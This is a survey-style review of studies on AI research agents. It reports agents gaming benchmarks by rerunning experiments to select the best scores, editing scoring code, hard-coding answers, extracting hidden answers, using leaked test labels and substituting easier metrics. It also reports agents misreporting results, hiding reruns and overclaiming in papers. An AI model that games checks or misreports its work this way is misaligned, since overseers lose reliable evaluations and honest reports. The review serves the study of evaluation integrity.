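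After struggling to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe it, submitted the best result for each dataset. This kind of selection inflates results more, because it raises every score separately. The logs show that both agents recognised that repeating runs would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from different points in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's did not mention them.

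When Owen and Bye excluded the gains from reruns, Fable 5's technique showed no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the legitimate part of Sol's method achieved only 15%. The comparison therefore depended on what counted as equal conditions as well as on which runs were selected. A method that gets more computing time than its baseline may score higher because of the extra time rather than the idea behind it.

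They think the reruns are probably a case of reward hacking (gaming the criterion), but leave open whether it was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The logs make simple ignorance an unlikely explanation. The study covers only one research problem and a handful of models, so it is a very limited measure of how often this happens.

Agents also misread their own results during a run, which can produce selection even without intent to mislead. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the records of existing runs, including 310 experiments in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results the agents read as improvements beat the run's previous best, but later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. Of the improvements agents claimed in 150 hardware design experiments, 29% were real, and later experiments built on 52%.

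Some of these errors are probably noise that the agent took for progress. Others may come from comparing a result with an old, weak version instead of the best one so far, which is the baseline problem on a smaller scale. The hardware agents also had to judge their progress without seeing the hidden grader's score. Whatever the cause, a useless change that looks like a gain can stay in the method, and the final paper may describe it as a contribution.

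### P-hacking

In statistics, the same practice is called p-hacking. An analyst tries different subgroups, outcomes or control variables until one gives a p-value below 0.05, then reports that analysis as if it had been the only one. If there is no real effect and the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 is significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the actual chance tends to be lower, but it is still well above 5%.

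A research agent can run 20 analyses in minutes, which makes it easy to report only the favorable ones. Much of the recent literature, however, concerns people who use language models as research tools. For example, a researcher might have a model label thousands of documents and then test a hypothesis on the labels. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) argues that rewording the prompt until the desired result appears is much like p-hacking.

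*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that a determined researcher could produce a false positive in 69.7% of cases and hide a real effect in 68.1%, even when choosing only among the study's seven best-performing models. The study tried a limited set of models and prompts, so someone who tried more could succeed more often. The risk of a wrong conclusion fell with model size but remained substantial for the largest models tested, which are now old. These figures measure what a person could get a model to produce, not how often agents p-hack unprompted.

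One experiment hints that agents may p-hack when they choose their own analyses. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes how agents were given the central questions of unpublished conference papers and six days each to work on them. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. One reviewer, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". This is one expert's reading of one paper, and he inferred the choices from the result. A direct test would give agents many datasets with no real effect and count how often they report one. A rate well above 5% would be evidence of p-hacking or bad statistics.

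The usual defence is preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this works only because the data do not exist yet. When the data come from a language model, a researcher can generate them privately, find an analysis that gives the desired result, and then register it. The paper proposes registering the plan for a model that has not come out yet.

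An agent working on an existing dataset can defeat preregistration in the same way, by trying analyses before it writes its plan. The timestamped plan file that *Into the Unknown* required shows the order in which the agent created its files, but not what it had already tried. To prevent this, the harness would have to withhold the outcome data from the agent until the plan was fixed.

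## Gaming the success criterion

Software cannot measure whether an agent has made a scientific advance, so task designers usually substitute a numerical score, such as a model's error on test data or the share of tests a program passes. The score is a good guide as long as the agent improves it by doing the intended work. But the agent can often improve the score more easily in other ways, and it has no reason to avoid them if it treats the score as the goal.

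One likely cause is the way models are trained. Developers improve models partly by rewarding high scores on automatically graded tasks, and a shortcut the grader misses earns the same reward as an honest solution. The experiments in this section don't test this explanation, because they all use models that were already trained.

An agent can substitute an easier metric, use an answer it found in the task materials, or interfere with the evaluation. Locking the scoring code prevents only interference. The agent can still copy an answer from the documentation or report a different metric.

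### Easier metrics and ready-made answers

Suppose the task is to build a model that detects a disease affecting 2% of patients, and the required metric is the share of cases the model finds. An agent that reports accuracy instead can claim 98% with a model that labels every patient healthy.

Fei and colleagues found that in 68.1% of their 800 runs, the agent replaced the metric the task required with one it could satisfy. This figure does not show why the agents switched. They may have lacked the data to calculate the required metric, in which case a substitute is reasonable if the agent discloses it.

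In two of the audit's tasks with numerical targets, an agent used a ready-made answer. One task was to train a model to solve differential equations from examples, and the score depended on the model's error on held-out inputs. For one equation, the documentation mentioned the exact solution, sin(πx). The agent checked that this function met the boundary conditions and submitted it as its prediction without reading the training data. Its error was close to zero. For a second equation, it put the known starting state into a standard formula, again without using any data.

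The mathematics was correct, and someone who only wanted the solution would have been right to use it. But the task was meant to test whether a method can learn solutions from data, which matters most for equations that nobody can solve by hand. The agent's submission would not help with those. The task's designers are partly to blame, since they left the answer in the documentation.

The other task concerned quantum error correction, which protects a quantum computer's data from noise. The agent had to search for the modification to an error-correcting code that left the fewest errors. Its program contained a real search, but the search was off by default, and during the evaluation the program returned a hard-coded answer.

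The agent disclosed this in a comment in the program, where it explained that the program would write out a precomputed answer and how to run the search instead. Fei and colleagues think the stored answer probably came from that search in an earlier session. If so, the answer may well be right, and programmers often save the output of a slow calculation. The run was still invalid as a test of searching, because the score came from a lookup. A grader could discover the lookup only by checking which part of the program had run.

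### When agents can change the evaluation

In machine-learning work, the script that computes the score often sits in the same folder as the code the agent is editing. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested what agents do with that access. The prompt told agents to improve the scores of models that predict credit risk, classify small images or judge the sentiment of a sentence, and did not mention tampering.

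Atinafu and Cohen recorded each edit and each file the training code opened. They also tested two protections for the evaluation, computing the score with a clean copy of the scoring code outside the agent's folder and blocking access to the test data during training. They first ran scripted attacks to see what was possible under each protection, then let the agents work on their own.

| Protection | Scripted tampering with the score | Scripted use of test data in training | Agents' own runs compromised |
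|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | 50% |
| Clean scoring code | Blocked | Succeeds | 0% |
| Test data blocked | Succeeds | Blocked | 50% |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked | 0% |

All the compromises in the agents' own runs came from changes to the scoring code. Atinafu and Cohen logged no attempt to use the test data in training, though their logging could miss files that a separate process opened.

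The 50% rate is not a good estimate for current agents because the two models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion), are small and old. It also pools equal numbers of runs from two agent designs and is the same for both models. That would happen if one design always edited the scoring code and the other never did, so the rate may depend more on the design than on the model. The benefit of clean scoring code is more likely to carry over to newer agents because it doesn't depend on the agent leaving the code alone. Clean scoring code added about 25–31% to the median running time in the agents' own runs.

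In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured gaming by altering the tests for programming tasks to conflict with the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, so a correct program fails and the pass rate is the rate of gaming.

Some of the tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. GPT-5 passed 76% of these when one test expected a wrong value, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short programming puzzles in which one test expected a wrong value.

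The 54% result is more convincing. When only one value is wrong, an agent might decide that the test is right and the specification is out of date, even though its instructions rule this out. But two tests that require different results from the same operation can't both be right. The agents passed anyway, by changing the tests or writing code that treated them as special cases.

GPT-5 passed 92% of puzzles with contradictory tests under a loose prompt, but only 1% when instructed to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. A similar change to the prompt had less effect on the SWE-bench tasks, where the pass rate fell from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the task by flagging it for a human reduced GPT-5's rate further, from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

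This suggests that some agents game a test because they have no accepted way to report that they can't pass it. The fabrication in MLR-Bench may have a similar cause. Zhong and colleagues tested 2025 models on programming rather than research, so the rates they found may not apply to current research agents.

### Shortcuts in the data

An agent can also game a score without altering the evaluation, by exploiting a flaw in the data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted such flaws in three prediction tasks. The agents could see their scores on a public test set, where exploiting the flaw worked, but not on a hidden test set, where it didn't.

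In one task, the records came in groups, as if each device had contributed several. The value to predict was:

y = βᵀx + b + noise

Here x is a list of 50 measurements, βᵀx is the part of y that a model can learn from them, and b is an offset shared by all records from the same device. The measurements contain no information about b. But the same devices appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can estimate a device's offset from its training records. The hidden test set contains only new devices, so the agent can't estimate their offsets this way.

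The shortcut can improve the public score a lot. If the standard deviation is 1 for the offsets and 0.1 for the noise, a model that has learned β perfectly still has a typical error of about 1.0, while one that also looks up the device can get close to 0.1.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents and had two judge models review the submissions. The judges classified 57.1% of the runs as gaming on average, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Among the runs with recorded experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

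The overall rate probably overstates deliberate cheating. The judges also counted cases where ordinary optimisation led the agent to a solution that failed on the hidden data. In half of the runs, the prompt simply asked for the best score. Using a device's past values is a sound method if the same devices will keep appearing, so some agents may have misunderstood the goal.

That excuse is weaker in the other half, where the prompt warned against such shortcuts, including overlapping groups and duplicate records. The rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

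Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had classified as gaming. But an agent can recognise a shortcut without treating it as wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its gaming runs and explicitly questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its gaming runs but submitted the solution anyway.

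Warnings may work better when they forbid a specific action. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites an experiment in which users repeatedly pressed agents to raise a public score. Many agents copied the public test labels or trained on them, but explicitly telling agents not to use those labels mostly stopped this. An agent can follow that rule without judging whether a method counts as leakage.

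### How a few gamed runs distort a measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the evaluation or used forbidden strategies. In one case, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

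The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting the attempts as failures may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do and gives a figure far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

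All three estimates also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected. An undetected shortcut counts as a success even under the standard method, so 11.3 hours is not a firm lower limit. METR instead concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

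Even a few gamed attempts can have a large effect on an average score. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results*, METR found gaming in 7 of 164 attempts by an earlier OpenAI model, o3, on one set of tasks. Counting those seven as successes would have put o3 well beyond human experts.

The effect can be even larger when someone keeps only the best run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (September 2026) examined 312 runs in which agents improved a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above one that left on time. Ten runs broke the rules on data use, and seven of them scored higher than every compliant run. The best score was 0.8293 overall and 0.7695 among the compliant runs. The original program scored 0.7148, so excluding the runs that broke the rules removes more than half of the apparent improvement.

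Only seven of the runs, about 3%, broke the rules. But if a team drew 20 of the runs at random and kept the one with the highest score, it would have about a 37% chance of keeping one of those seven.

Although the test set was hidden, some of the agents broke the rules by training on a labelled file meant only for evaluation. The file covered the same year as the flights in the test set, so training on it probably helped the agents predict them. The researchers found the violations by tracing how each delivered program used the data. They make no claim about the agents' intent.

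### Experiments with little gaming

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found no significant gaming when agents spent six days on research questions from unpublished conference papers. The researchers reviewed the model's raw outputs and all the code the agents had committed. The agents started with more marketable claims, but when the evidence contradicted those claims, they dropped them and reported negative results. Subagents (helpers that the main agent assigned tasks) invented or misreported results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to check such work, caught all five cases.

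Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented experiments and data, a narrow definition of gaming. Some of their collaborators thought settling on a negative result too early was a similar fault. The study is also too small to show that gaming is rare. Even if none of its five runs, including the pilots, involved gaming, the true rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

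The agents had something like a score to aim for, since they knew the conference's review criteria and received reviews from several AI tools. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they responded mostly by adding caveats to their papers instead of inventing better results. But both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient external reviewer and cited its favourable verdict in their final reports, which is a mild version of choosing an easier metric.

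Papers in *Into the Unknown* also almost never failed the overt-cheating criteria that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tallied. The agents in that study had a description of the grading but no single number to maximise.

### Whether gaming depends on a visible score

Agents often substitute metrics even when they have no score to watch. Fei and colleagues report metric substitution in 68.1% of 800 runs, or about 545, and only 240 of the 800 had a numerical target. Even if the agent had substituted a metric in all 240, it must also have done so in at least 305 of the 560 open-ended runs, or 54%.

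Fei and colleagues argue that adding a score only changes the form of gaming, because agents then fit their work to the grader, as in the equation and error-correction runs. They don't compare the tasks that have targets with the open-ended ones, because the two groups cover different subjects and kinds of contribution. Their audit therefore can't show whether a score makes gaming more or less common overall.

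A visible score doesn't always lead to gaming. In one BaitBench task, the labels were random, so there was nothing to learn, yet the judges found gaming in only 16.3% of runs. The rate is low partly because agents often used the test labels while exploring, and the judges didn't count this unless it affected the submitted solution.

Prasad and colleagues also tried autoresearch, a program in which an agent repeatedly edits a small language model's training code and keeps the changes that improve its score. They saw no clear cheating in a few pilot runs, even after they told the agent that strong results were essential. They suspected that the program's strict routine of logging each experiment helped prevent cheating. But when they asked agents in BaitBench to judge each experiment's validity while logging it, 56.3% of runs involved gaming, compared with 55.6% without that request.

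ImpossibleBench comes closest to a direct test. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful gaming fell almost to zero. But agents can't tailor their code to tests they can't see, so this result doesn't show that they were less inclined to game. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average gaming rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. Feedback therefore seems to increase gaming slightly, at least on tasks that are impossible to pass honestly.

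A better experiment would give the same agents the same tasks and shortcuts, show the score to only half of them, and use the logs to count how often each half tried the shortcuts. Comparing BaitBench with open-ended research can't replace this, because the models, prompts and tasks all differ. Gaming is also easier to detect when there is a score, since an auditor can compare the score with the result on hidden data. Open-ended research has no such check, so some of the difference in observed gaming between the two settings may be due to undetected gaming.

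## Conclusions that outrun the evidence

An agent that never games a score can still claim more than its results support. Careful researchers run tests that their idea could fail, notice when it fails, and then change their claim. An agent can go wrong at any of these steps, and a mistake at any of them could cause the overexcitement that Trehan and Chopra saw in their agents.

Knowing where an agent went wrong is useful because the remedies differ. If the agent has written down a flaw, Fei and colleagues point out that the harness could reject the paper until the agent changes either the result or the claim. But if the agent never considered a second explanation, the run files contain nothing to compare with the first explanation.

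### Ideas that agents never put at risk

In 44.6% of Fei and colleagues' runs, the agent made its hypothesis practically impossible to disprove. The agent that would give up its view only under a condition very unlikely to be met made the same error. In 39.2% of the runs, the agent reasoned backward from the conclusion it intended to draw.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked more closely at how agents test their ideas. They ran three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) in two simple harnesses, with more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. Four domains, including molecular simulation, mostly require carrying out a known procedure. A fifth, planning a chemical synthesis, requires searching through many possible routes. In the other three, the agent has to work out something hidden,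 such as a molecule's structure, the layout of a resistor network, or which metal ions are in a solution. In the ion task, it can add reagents, heat the sample or do a flame test, but the sample is limited, so it has to choose tests that distinguish between the remaining candidates.

To analyse reasoning, the researchers sampled runs from the harness that has the model write out its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in these runs as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and linked the steps that depended on each other. The researchers then searched these networks for patterns. A cycle of hypothesis, test and update, for example, is a sign that the agent learned from a failed prediction.

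In 53% of the runs, the agent stated a hypothesis without designing an experiment to test it. The rate was 63% in the three domains with something hidden to find, where testing matters most. In only 7% of runs did the agent use several independent lines of evidence to evaluate one hypothesis.

### Results that agents collect and ignore

Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents also ran tests and then ignored the results in 68% of runs. The rate was highest, at 82%, in domains that mostly require following a procedure, yet the best agents came close to full marks on the more guided tasks there. Many of the results ignored in those domains probably didn't matter, such as a message confirming that a step had worked. The 60% rate in domains where agents had to find something hidden is more worrying.

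The labels also depend on what the agent wrote, so an agent that used a result without mentioning it would appear to have ignored the result. The labelling itself seems fairly reliable. In a check on 25 runs, the model agreed with human annotators 95.7% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. These percentages do not correct for chance agreement.

Agents revised a belief in response to refuting evidence in only 26% of runs, and in 71% they never updated a belief. Both percentages are of all runs, including any in which the agent's first idea was right and it had nothing to revise, so the share of refutations that led to a revision may be higher than 26%.

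Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve results in the procedural domains. In synthesis planning, molecular structure and ion identification, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The experiment measured whether agents succeeded, so it does not show whether they handled evidence any better.

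### Correct results with the wrong explanation

An agent can get a correct result and attach an explanation that its own data contradict. *Position* (Eulig, 2026) studied this with a simulated light detector in ice. The agents had to determine whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. A muon travels in a straight line, and one short stretch of its path sends light directly at the detector, producing a sharp burst of early photons. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first is therefore a good measure, and it is higher for muons.

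Five agents running Claude Opus 4.6 received the question with no hint about what to measure. Three of them calculated a similar-looking share, but counted photons in the first 20–25% of each event's duration instead of in a fixed time window.

| Average at a distance of 10 metres | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of photons in the first 20–25% of the event | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Share of photons within 1 nanosecond of the first | 0.17 | 0.37 |

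The agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper early burst of light than muons, when in fact muons produce the sharper one. Their measure, the share of light in the first quarter of an event's duration, was affected by the number of photons. A typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14, so electron events were more likely to include a few very late photons. If a late photon stretches an event from 40 to 200 nanoseconds, the first quarter grows from 10 to 50 nanoseconds and contains most of the light. At 25 metres, where both particles leave about four photons, the difference disappeared.

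The measure did separate the particles at 10 metres, so someone checking only the result would have accepted it. Calculating the share for a fixed nanosecond would have refuted the three agents' explanation. They already had the data, but none of them did the calculation.

Another agent made a claim that its own tables contradicted. Eulig gave five agents background information that falsely claimed that electrons would have the larger share of early photons. All five checked this against their data and rejected it. One of them then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and said that the geometry of a muon's path spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It did not test this claim, although its own table put the muon spread at 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres, barely above the electron's.

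Eulig found a correct-looking result with a wrong explanation in four of 20 runs with Opus 4.6 and three of eight with Gemini 2.5 models. One person classified all the runs, and Opus had only five runs per prompt, so the study shows that this error happens but not how often. When agents were required to ask what could be wrong with their conclusions, none of the five Opus runs had the error, but both Gemini runs did. In four of those Opus runs, though, the agent had settled on measures, such as the number of photons, for which it offered no explanation that could be wrong.

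To check such claims, Eulig proposes working out what the agent's explanation predicts in a setting the agent did not use to support it, then looking at the data there. This simple check caught four of the seven cases. To catch the other three, Eulig had to calculate the fixed-nanosecond share, which requires knowing a sound measure in advance. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so their detection rate on new cases is unknown, and a wrong explanation can still pass.

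### Answers that survive the loss of their evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether agents' answers depend on the data. They edited the data files behind 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. In one version they removed the evidence for the correct answer, and in another they reversed it so that the data supported a different option. They checked every edit with a statistic chosen in advance and used the same prompt for every version.

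| What the agent received | Result for three Claude models in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| The original data | 95% correct |
| The question without any data | 83% correct |
| Data with the evidence removed | 35% of runs reported that the data could not settle the question |
| Data with the evidence reversed | 61% of runs followed the new evidence, and 30% kept the original answer |

Even when agents reported that the evidence was missing, they gave the original answer 84% of the time. Only 41% of runs gave the correct answer on the original data, reacted when the evidence was missing, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. The two GPT-5.6 models that Zhang and Li tested scored 33% and 35% on the same measure.

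One question was which of four genes researchers had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. After Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that it was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". All 16 runs with the gene deleted chose PECAM1, and only three reported that the data were not enough to answer the question. When Zhang and Li instead swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, 11 of the 16 runs still chose PECAM1.

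Many of these answers were reasonable. The agents had to choose one of the options, and the question was about what researchers had done, which no edit to the data can change. A biologist who found PAX7 active in endothelial cells would also suspect a labelling mistake before new biology, and in this case would have been right. Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might distrust such data, but they found that in most runs where the agent kept the original answer after a reversal, it never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only 67% of the time.

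The agents had partly noticed the problem. When asked to rate how well the data supported their answer, they claimed full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer after a reversal. When Zhang and Li added an option saying the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose the original answer less than half as often after losing the evidence. In ImpossibleBench, giving agents a way to report the problem had a similar effect on some of them.

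Zhang and Li investigated why agents kept their answers by replacing the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with the data hardly changed. Agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names. They could evidently analyse the data, but what they remembered about the genes seems to have outweighed it. The codes also removed other clues to meaning, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

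### Flaws that stay in the paper

The building-energy agent noticed a problem but left the claim in its abstract unchanged, and agents did something similar in 82.5% of the runs in Fei and colleagues' audit. Agents also overclaimed or concealed negative results in 78.1% of runs. Given these two rates, at least 60.6% of runs must have had both problems. Agents omitted critical limitations in 62.2% of runs and did not address contrary evidence in 60.8%.

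The 78.1% figure includes both exaggeration and concealment, so outright concealment could be much rarer. The 82.5% figure depends partly on which flaws the agents caught in their self-reviews, since an agent that overlooked all its flaws could not be counted as recording one and then ignoring it. An auditor therefore can't use this rate to judge which of two agents is more careful without also knowing how many flaws each one missed.

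Agents can also diagnose a problem correctly and then spend their time on something else. In one of Fei and colleagues' runs, the score was the average over six problems, and the agent correctly identified its −12.1 on one of them as the main reason the average was low. After one unsuccessful attempt to improve that result, the agent worked on a problem where it was already ahead, which raised the average by only 0.07. Halving the deficit on the worst problem would have raised it by about 1.0. The agent had concluded that it lacked the data to do better there, which may have been true.

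### Two papers that reported negative results

The main counterevidence comes from Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents dropped attractive claims when the results went against them. In their method, called shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

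They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas paper is about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The TabPFN paper is about detecting when new data differ from the data previously given to a model that makes predictions from tables. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in a harness called OpenClaw, with $3,000 for model use, additional money for computing, and six days including a one-day extension. A second copy of the model reviewed the finished PDF without seeing the rest of the work, and the agent could also send drafts to three outside AI review tools.

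The Personas agent planned to show that traits trained into a model carry over to behaviour it was not trained on, but dropped the claim when an early test showed no such effect. It later abandoned its new headline claim because of the result of comparing its method with a rival given the same training budget. During the extension, it spent nine hours testing another method, which failed, and recorded the failure. The TabPFN agent gave up each of its initial ideas as experiments failed. When a later experiment seemed to overturn its negative finding, it checked the statistics and found an error.

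These agents revised their claims several times, which few of the agents in Ríos-García and colleagues' sample did. The researchers who wrote the original papers still scored the Personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1, both rejections. They thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to their own early ones, and they were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run experiments for hundreds of GPU hours. Their main objections were to the choice of data and experiments, the lack of a new contribution, and the writing.

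Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring reasons for the failures in the agents' logs.

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement about what is publishable | The agents relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings |
| Uncreative responses to problems | When reviews criticised the research design, the agents narrowed the claim or added caveats instead of designing a better experiment |
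| Ineffective backtracking | The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and never changed direction after that |
| Poor awareness of resources | The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent |
| Instruction drift | Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used its credit for the best review tool |

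Several of these faults make a negative result hard to trust. If a small experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops an idea after one failure will drop 70% of its good ideas. Both agents also started with their most ambitious ideas, so quick rejections left them with the least interesting ones.

A negative conclusion can also be an overclaim. After its early attempts failed, the TabPFN agent argued that the model's internal signals could not provide the detector it was looking for. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this step "a huge leap". The agent's own reviewer had objected that failures with six hand-designed statistics did not prove that no advantage existed. The agent submitted the claim despite this correct objection, as happened with the papers in Fei and colleagues' audit.

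To check whether the harness or the model caused the failure, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Sol also reported a negative finding after experiments that were too small, although it used a dataset with a real shift rather than a synthetic one. It made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

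The graders may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing, whereas a human team could have stopped.

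### Why the studies differ

A better model can't be the whole reason that Kirgis and colleagues' agents revised their claims more readily. Those agents used Opus 4.8, which had the fewest recorded failures of the eight systems in Fei and colleagues' audit, but overclaiming was still among its ten most common failures. The model may explain more of the contrast with Ríos-García and colleagues, who tested older models.

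Opus 4.8 had six days in the shadow evaluations, compared with four hours in Fei and colleagues' runs. In the shorter runs, the self-review came at the end, when an agent that found a broken baseline might have had no time to retrain it. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that limited time and computing may have contributed to some of the failures. But the agents in the shadow evaluations finished with money and time to spare, so the number of reviews may have mattered more than the hours. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision before its original deadline, and each round was a chance to drop a claim. Neither study varied the number of reviews, so this explanation is only a guess.

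The questions also differed. Zhang and Li found that agents followed the data much more often when they had no remembered answer to fall back on. The agents in the shadow evaluations worked on questions with no published answers, which may have made it easier for them to accept a negative result. Their claims were also mostly about whether a method worked, and a failed experiment directly contradicts such a claim. In Eulig's study, by contrast, the experiment succeeded without contradicting the explanation of why photons arrive early.

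Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the graders were looking for different things. Kirgis and colleagues were searching for hidden or misrepresented results when they found that agents gave up marketable claims. The complaint about a huge leap came from an expert judging whether the conclusion followed. Fei and colleagues put both faults in one category, and their judge would probably have counted the TabPFN paper as overclaiming. Even if the Personas paper had no such fault, one overclaiming paper out of two would not be surprising, since a rate of 78.1% would produce that result about a third of the time.

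## Which errors shrink as models improve

People disagree about how many of these errors better models will fix. The most hopeful view is that coding and execution errors will mostly disappear, because newer models write better code and repair more crashes. Fei and colleagues expect unsupported claims to persist even in stronger models, because nothing requires an agent to compare its paper with its files. Succi, Coveney and Hansen argue in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) that making models' predictions reliable enough for science by making the models bigger would take an unsustainable amount of resources.

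These views lead to different predictions. If better models are enough, code faults should become rarer with each new model. If Fei and colleagues are right, the gap between papers and files should stay about the same until someone requires agents to check it. If Succi and colleagues are right, each gain in accuracy should take vastly more resources than the last.

### Four meanings of scale

People use "scale" to mean several things. A model can have more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its developer can train it with more computation, usually on more data. The developer can also release a new version, which may be larger but also differs in its data and training methods. The same model can also do more computation per task by reasoning longer, taking more steps or running more experiments.

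Studies of research agents rarely vary only one of these factors. Lee and colleagues' *Into the Unknown* benchmark, in which nine agents wrote 15 papers each, compares successive releases from the same developers, and shorter runs with longer ones. Fei and colleagues compare eight models, mostly from different developers, which could differ in every respect. The effect of size is especially hard to isolate because developers seldom publish the parameter counts of their leading models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) has the closest comparison, between GPT-5 mini and the smaller GPT-5 nano. Succi and colleagues' argument is only about training, so it covers parameters, data and training computation but not the work a model does on each task.

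### Invented references since 2023

Of these errors, invented references have been measured the longest. Niimi reports that a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. Niimi's own test of GPT-4.1 found 17%. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study with higher rates, and *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 newer models.

| Year | Model | Share of references invented or invalid |
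|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 55% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 18% |
| 2024 | Llama 2 7B | 77% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 47% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 17% |
| 2026 | 13 models in *GhostCite* | 14.2% to 94.9% |
| 2026 | Ten models in *How LLMs Cite* | 11.4% to 56.8% |

These figures do not form a trend. GPT-4 has a rate of 18% in one study and 47% in another, so the choice of topics and prompts can matter more than several years of progress. Niimi's 17% comes from only 100 references, and the true rate could be from about 11% to 26%. A newer model isn't necessarily better. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out more than two years after GPT-4 and has the 56.8% rate.

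Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons across studies because every model gets the same prompts. In *How LLMs Cite*, GPT-5 nano hallucinated 23.3% of its references and the larger GPT-5 mini 11.4%. Each model produced more than 3,000 references, so chance can't explain the difference. This suggests that larger models hallucinate fewer references, although the two models may also differ in how OpenAI trained them.

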